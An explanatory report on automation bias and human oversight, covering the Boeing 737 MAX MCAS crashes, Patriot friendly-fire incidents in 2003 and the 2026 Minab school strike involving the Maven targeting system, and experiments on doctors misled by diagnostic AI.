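On 10 March 2019, shortly after flight 302 left Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and a general caution light came on. Within seconds, the displays showed messages that the left and right readings did not match, first for speed and then for altitude.

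*Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* describes what followed. It comes from the BEA, the French investigation agency, which helped recover the flight recorders' data. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure called for leaving it off. The third attempt succeeded, but the autopilot was using a false minimum speed and lowered the nose to accelerate towards it. It disconnected after 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and neither pilot mentioned the speed or altitude messages.

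Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with 100 to 125 pounds of force (about 45 to 57 kilograms) but used the electric trim for only two seconds. MCAS activated again, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled the second movement but not the first. The crew then turned off the electric trim, the central step of the procedure, so the third MCAS command had no effect.

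The switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, leaving the stabilizer at 2.3 units. They now had to correct it by turning a wheel by hand against the force of the air, which grew as the aircraft accelerated past its limit of 340 knots. The flight data contain two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft went into a dive nobody could have survived.

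Michael Stumo's daughter died on flight 302. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020) quotes Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Sullenberger explained that one failed sensor could set off loud false warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. On flight 302 the overspeed warning was real, because the aircraft had reached 360 to 375 knots. The pilots had to tell a false stall warning from a true overspeed warning while pulling on the control column with both arms.

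### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

Boeing's defenders pointed out that there was a procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Pilots were supposed to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic thrust, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. They did not need to know what was moving the stabilizer. The crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash had saved the aircraft this way, and the Ethiopian pilots also had the FAA's November warning.

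Both accident crews also made mistakes that had little to do with MCAS. Indonesian investigators found weaknesses in the Lion Air pilots' manual flying, use of checklists and communication that their training records had already shown. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) notes that the investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance and the Florida supplier.

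The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in December 2022, listed only MCAS as the probable cause. The BEA and the NTSB had asked the investigators to cover the crew's performance more fully and, when that failed, to attach the agencies' comments. The BEA agreed with the report about MCAS but thought the crew's inadequate actions and poor coordination had also contributed, especially before MCAS first activated. It criticised the captain for insisting on the autopilot, using too little electric trim and not reducing thrust. The first officer had about 300 flying hours and seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. The airline had sent the MCAS warning through a document app, which could not show whether pilots had read or understood it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation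 thought the pilots' performance had mattered more than the design.

The point about thrust is persuasive because at a lower speed the crew would have needed less force on the column and the trim wheel, and might have recovered after using the cutout switches. The Ethiopian report left out something that airlines could have learned from. The lack of discussion in the cockpit resembles that on Air France flight 447.

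But the runaway-stabilizer procedure was harder to find and use than Boeing's defenders suggested. The BEA thought the crew should have started with the stall procedure, because of the stick shaker, and then followed the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Pilots lower the nose in the stall procedure but set it 10 degrees above the horizon in the airspeed checklist. The runaway-stabilizer procedure became relevant later, when the flaps were up. The pilots thus needed three procedures for one broken sensor, and nothing in the cockpit indicated which was most urgent.

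The crew that survived is also weaker evidence than it seems. They had a third pilot who could watch while the others flew, they countered several activations before using the switches, and the captain then turned the system back on to see what would happen. They coped, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews, including this one, had responded as Boeing assumed in its safety assessment.

Two of the three crews crashed. If only one crew in 100 would fail in this situation, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would be about 1 in 3,400. The crews were not a random sample, because they came from two airlines and two of them flew the same aircraft. Even so, the result is very hard to reconcile with the one-in-10,000 failure rate that the single-sensor design required.

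Better-trained crews might therefore have saved one or both flights, but the design would still have been unacceptable. Manufacturers sell airliners all over the world and have to plan for the pilots that airlines actually employ, including inexperienced ones on a bad day. The NTSB's September 2019 report was about the design. When the NTSB published it, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the report did not analyse the actions of the accident pilots.

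### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount it could move the stabilizer among the safety issues it reviewed. The FAA explains that the new software compares the two sensors and, if they differ too much, turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and tells the crew. MCAS can now activate only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and it can no longer move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. These changes fix the original fault without requiring the crew to respond quickly.

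The NTSB was more concerned about other aircraft, because manufacturers could still make the same assumptions. In seven recommendations, it asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert a failure might set off, and to require the same for all other airliners certified in the US. It also wanted tested methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and cockpit systems that show which action comes first when several alerts appear together. The board compared the accidents with flight 447, whose crew also could not match a stream of messages to the right procedure.

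Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One section requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about an airliner, as the FAA's *N 8110.120* explains. For any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, this includes how the system works and how it can fail. The FAA had lacked this kind of information about MCAS.

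The US already had some rules on human factors. One that the FAA published in 2013 requires cockpit designs to minimise crew errors and help pilots detect and manage those they make. But Boeing had applied for approval of the MAX in 2012, before the rule existed. The FAA also excused the MAX from parts of an earlier rule that updated the standards for cockpit alerts, because the aircraft was a version of an older design. Under the 2020 law, new airliners would need a modern alerting system after December 2022. Congress then exempted two further versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

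Reaction times have been harder to settle. In 2023 a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association was still making recommendations on assumptions about crews, pilot response times and which pilots should represent airline crews in tests (GAMA, 2023). The FAA revised its rules for flight controls and safety assessments in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), but did not set a standard response time based on tests with ordinary airline crews. The revised rules apply to new applications for approval, so nearly all the airliners flying in 2026 have safety assessments that manufacturers wrote under the older rules.

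## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and AI-assisted targeting in 2026

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American soldiers operating a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft. A Patriot battery is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. The soldiers had about a minute to act, compared with the four seconds or so in which Boeing assumed pilots would deal with a fault, and they followed their training and rules. In all, US Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion and killed three people. Investigators published detailed findings about those errors. The Pentagon has not done the same for a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, when US forces were using an AI targeting program, so much of what the public knows about that decision comes from unnamed officials.

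### The British Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry that followed.

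The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classifies each track (the radar's record of one moving object) partly by how the object flies. The descending Tornado matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

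The computer also took into account whether the object identified itself. Military aircraft carry an IFF ("identification friend or foe") system, which answers a radio challenge with a code. The Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had tested its encrypted code, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the system had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but the crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

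The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and got no reply to their challenge. The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so what looked like two pieces of evidence were not independent. Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would have replied.

All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery could not challenge the aircraft with it because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes mattered only if Mode 1 still worked despite the Tornado's fault, which is doubtful if the system had lost power.

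The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no wide picture of the air traffic around them, although other units had information that could have helped. The inquiry thought that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

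Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could be fatal if the missile was real. Their training had focused on general types of threat rather than on Iraq's weapons or spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, while the British inquiry calls them fully trained. Both can be true, since a soldier can finish the course without having seen the system make a mistake.

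Firing was a commission error, but it is less clear that the crew showed automation bias, because they had almost no other evidence to weigh against the computer's classification.

### The American F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. This precaution failed in April, as the US Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*.

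Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

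The interceptor was a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The order meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other. The commanders had tried to add a human decision, but they attached it to a switch that people normally use to get ready, so whoever gave the order had to remember that its meaning had changed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

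The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged Patriot a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, the ninth probably succeeded, and none of the missiles did any damage.

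Over the same 30 days, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriots, or 18 percent, ended with the loss of a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that time, so the rate per flight was only one in 20,500. An operator deciding whether to fire needs the rate per engagement, because it shows how often the computer is wrong when it reports a missile. That rate depends on how many real missiles there are as well as on how often the computer makes mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 percent of the engagements.

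The task force similarly described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system, which would require new software, displays and training.

The task force was blunter about identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. It also found that air-defence systems shared less data than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

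### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's head of air defence, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and was not surprised by the shootdowns. In 1992 he had warned in a paper that the Army would have trouble if it relied on the automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

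Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's origins. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and the tracks are more ambiguous. The logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it therefore issued guidance against using the automatic mode.

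That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Experts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot. Hawley says the Army did not act on reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then shortened operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. Hawley says the idea that a more automated system needs less expertise is one of the most common myths about automation.

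Operators thus became monitors of a machine they had been told to trust. Armed Forces Journal reports that Vane worried about their lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". Both could have been predicted from laboratory experiments on complacency. The Army's own board also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly, so the training produced operators who, like the software, coped badly with unfamiliar situations.

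Hawley gave his warning 11 years before the shootdowns, so it was not hindsight. But his diagnosis fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, operators who thoroughly understood the modes might have realised what the order to make the launchers ready would do. A more thoughtful crew facing the Tornado would still have had no communications link, no Mode 1 codes and only a minute to decide.

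Hawley says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising a complex automated system, and that expecting people to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught crews to question its classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

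### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy defends its ships with Aegis, which, like Patriot, can identify threats and fire at them automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two to show how much depends on the organisation using the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. They can also turn on separate automatic rules for identifying tracks, removing false ones and firing, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

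Navy training also presented the equipment as fallible. A 1991 manual warned that a missing IFF reply might mean faulty equipment, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If there was no time, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. With one minute to decide, an Aegis crew following this manual might have fired at the Tornado too.

Human control did not prevent a worse disaster in July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew gave too little weight to the ship's automated system. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before.

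These cases are too few to show which approach is safer. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster and may partly reflect its lessons. One clear advantage of the Navy's approach is that more people examine a track before the ship fires, but this helps only if they believe the display when it contradicts what they expect.

### What is established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other estimates go up to about 180.

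Physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security reports that video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and that experts found the missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have them, but no US official has offered evidence. According to Airwars, the US military had said by June that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, but had not formally admitted harming civilians.

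Anyone who looked for recent information about the building could have found out that it was a school. It had once been part of the base, but a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

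US forces were using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and the data company Palantir has been the project's main industry partner since Google withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, but this does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target.

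### What officials told reporters

No official findings have been published to settle the matter. The head of US Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the findings had been almost complete for months and that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to hold them until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

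Unnamed officials have offered three explanations, and the best supported is outdated intelligence. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible and that old target data might have caused the mistake. This fits the satellite images, because a file from before 2015 would have shown the building as part of the base.

The second explanation is that commanders ignored warnings. CNN's sources said that the military's databases had flagged intelligence about possible targets in Iran as badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. In KEYT's version of the story, two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the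 alerts were built into the software in which staff prepare targets. If this is right, Minab differs from the Royal Majesty in that commanders chose to override the warnings the system displayed, whereas the ship's officers did not notice theirs.

Over-reliance on AI is the third explanation and the hardest to assess. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a September Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that too much reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. These accounts are compatible, because relying too much on a tool is a human error. Choosing between them would require knowing what Maven displayed about the building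 and whether anyone skipped a check because of it, which neither account establishes.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but it may be right in a narrow sense, because software that combines its sources correctly will still pass on an error in one of them, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot correctly followed a wrong position.

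Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted military use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). A supplier may therefore be unable to tell whether its component contributed to an accident, which makes the component harder to correct.

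### A thousand targets in a day

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, also insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news. But Maven helped select and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Tech Brew quotes experts who think human oversight at that pace is becoming a rubber stamp.

Hitting a thousand targets in 24 hours does not by itself prove that the targets were approved without proper review. The rate works out to one target every 86 seconds, so if one officer had approved them all in turn, each would have received little more time than the Patriot crew gave the Tornado. But many people can review targets at once, and they can start before the war begins. Semafor describes reviewers looking over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of one person's attention over two days would take about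 42 people working 12-hour shifts, a manageable number for the US military.

The information reviewers had matters more than the time they spent on it. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. They might have spotted the school within a few minutes in a recent photo, but even an hour with the old file would not have revealed it. If one file in 200 is wrong in this way, a list of 1,000 targets contains about five such errors, and reviewers who see only the files will approve them all.

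Human approval is therefore a safeguard only if the approver has evidence that could change the decision and can stop the strike without having to justify the delay. Otherwise, it mainly determines who takes the blame. Lawfare argues that the real problem at Minab was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. Staff cuts would have weakened that process. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had scaled back its office for preventing civilian harm before the war.

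More automation could help here. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would be independent of the military's own files and take a computer seconds.

### The case for speed and the policy on human judgement

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks highly automated defence is clearly necessary against a large missile attack, because people would be overwhelmed. He also thinks operators who distrust the system and keep interfering are dangerous. When attacking, a faster force can strike before the enemy moves its weapons or fires back. Central Command says that AI sifts huge amounts of data in seconds and helps commanders decide faster, and Palantir's technology chief says that Maven shortens a slow, paperwork-heavy process,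 according to Particle.news.

This argument is much stronger for an incoming missile than for a building. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a real missile would have reached them by then. The school in Minab had been in the same place, behind its own wall, for about ten years. Planners could have checked fixed targets before the war began without losing the military value of surprise on the first day.

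The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It does require realistic testing, training, and controls that give trained operators clear feedback on what the system is doing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

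The word "appropriate" could apply to both the minute the Patriot crew had and a long investigation of a target. Hawley saw the same weakness in an older requirement that such weapons remain under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience developers and users could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The directive is also about weapons. Maven recommends targets to people, who then send a missile to fixed coordinates, so formally a human makes every choice the directive covers. The directive's requirements for autonomous weapons might not have applied to the software that helped choose the targets in Iran, even if nobody had time to question its recommendations.

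## Doctors making diagnoses with AI

Unlike a reviewer who sees only an outdated target file, a doctor who uses diagnostic AI can usually check it against independent evidence, because she can look at the scan or listen to the heart herself, and she often has more than a minute to do so. Medicine is therefore a good place to find out whether independent evidence is enough to stop experts from following a machine's mistakes. Medical researchers have run large trials that compare experts with and without the machine. The technology is already common, especially in radiology, where doctors read X-rays and other scans. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

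### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that AI helps doctors comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. About 90 percent of these mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44 percent.

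*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports a trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers helps only if they would have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which tend to be aggressive and which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

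In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The researchers set out to show that AI did not increase them by more than 20 percent, and they succeeded.

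Radiologists using AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, without raising more false alarms. Most of this improvement comes from screening, which found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. That group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Unless the difference is due to chance, the other 1.2 were cancers that would have appeared more than two years later or never caused trouble. The MASAI trial did not measure how many were harmless, or whether fewer women died. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, argues in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute measure for deaths.

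Studies in other countries found similar gains. In a German study of about 463,000 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In the Korean programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

AI also helps in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights possible growths raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the software also leads doctors to remove 11 to 39 percent more harmless growths, and that no randomised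 trial has yet shown that it prevents bowel cancers or deaths.

These trials measure the combined performance of doctor and AI, including any mistakes doctors made because they followed the AI. Researchers can count those mistakes only if they know when the AI was wrong and what the doctor would have decided alone.

### Wrong advice and experienced readers

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

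| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer mistakes, no patient depended on the answers in the experiment, and it compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice.

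*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how readers of brain scans respond to an AI's false alarms about aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked something harmless. Very experienced readers did better, rating 19 of 30 as normal both times. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experience can give complete protection.

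Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. One of the researchers said that an expert can test an AI's explanation against what she already knows, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

When an AI misses a cancer, it leaves no mark for the radiologist to examine, as a false alarm would, and the radiologist may look less carefully. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Missing a cancer because the AI did not mark it is an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when their computer aid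 gave no prompt.

Doctors can also assess a case correctly and still follow an AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Similarly, the airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message had broken a rule they endorsed.

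Wrong advice from people can mislead doctors about as much. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell about equally. Doctors who have been taught about AI can also be misled. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received erroneous suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

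### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A doctor may also have to notice when a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 48 participants, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors.

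Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with sound waves displayed on a screen. The researchers told participants the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right on 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

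Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes users commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81 percent of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58 percent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than the second group's unaided first answers. Those first answers did not get significantly less accurate during the experiment, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

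Participants did not do better when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, those who had done so were right on 52 percent of the sounds, compared with 65 percent for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points and the two groups did about equally well overall.

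Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had.

The AI's advertised accuracy may explain why an independent judgement helped so little. Suppose a doctor is right on 80 percent of heart sounds, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96 percent accurate, then out of 1,000 sounds, only the AI will be right on 192 and only the doctor on 32. Even if she listens first and forms her own opinion, she has no reason to prefer it when they disagree, because the AI will be right six times out of seven.

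Participants did not learn whether their answers were right, so their only clue that the AI was failing was that they disagreed with it more often. A participant who is right 80 percent of the time would expect to disagree with a 90 percent accurate AI on 2.6 sounds out of ten and with a 60 percent accurate one on 4.4, a difference that is easy to miss in so short a run. With an AI that was always wrong, she would disagree on eight out of ten, which should have been striking. But in the group that first judged the sounds unaided, participants' confidence in those answers fell even though their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's. With only two possible answers, anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing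 its answers.

The experiment has several limits. Every participant went through the same rapid decline in the AI's accuracy, in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The last block changed both the AI's accuracy and the pictures, so the results cannot separate their effects. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. The study found no measurable effect of experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors and could have missed a real effect. In practice, though, AI failures are usually subtler and doctors are busier, which would make a failing system harder to notice.

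Hundreds of hospitals in the United States adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Hospitals had missed this failure. Doctors could identify a false alert by examining the patient, but they got no alert to investigate when the model missed a case, and no individual doctor saw enough patients to work out how often that happened.

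### Correct judgements overturned in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same 20 at least two weeks later with a real AI program that was very accurate on about half of them. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds each.

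The AI reduced the estimates' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

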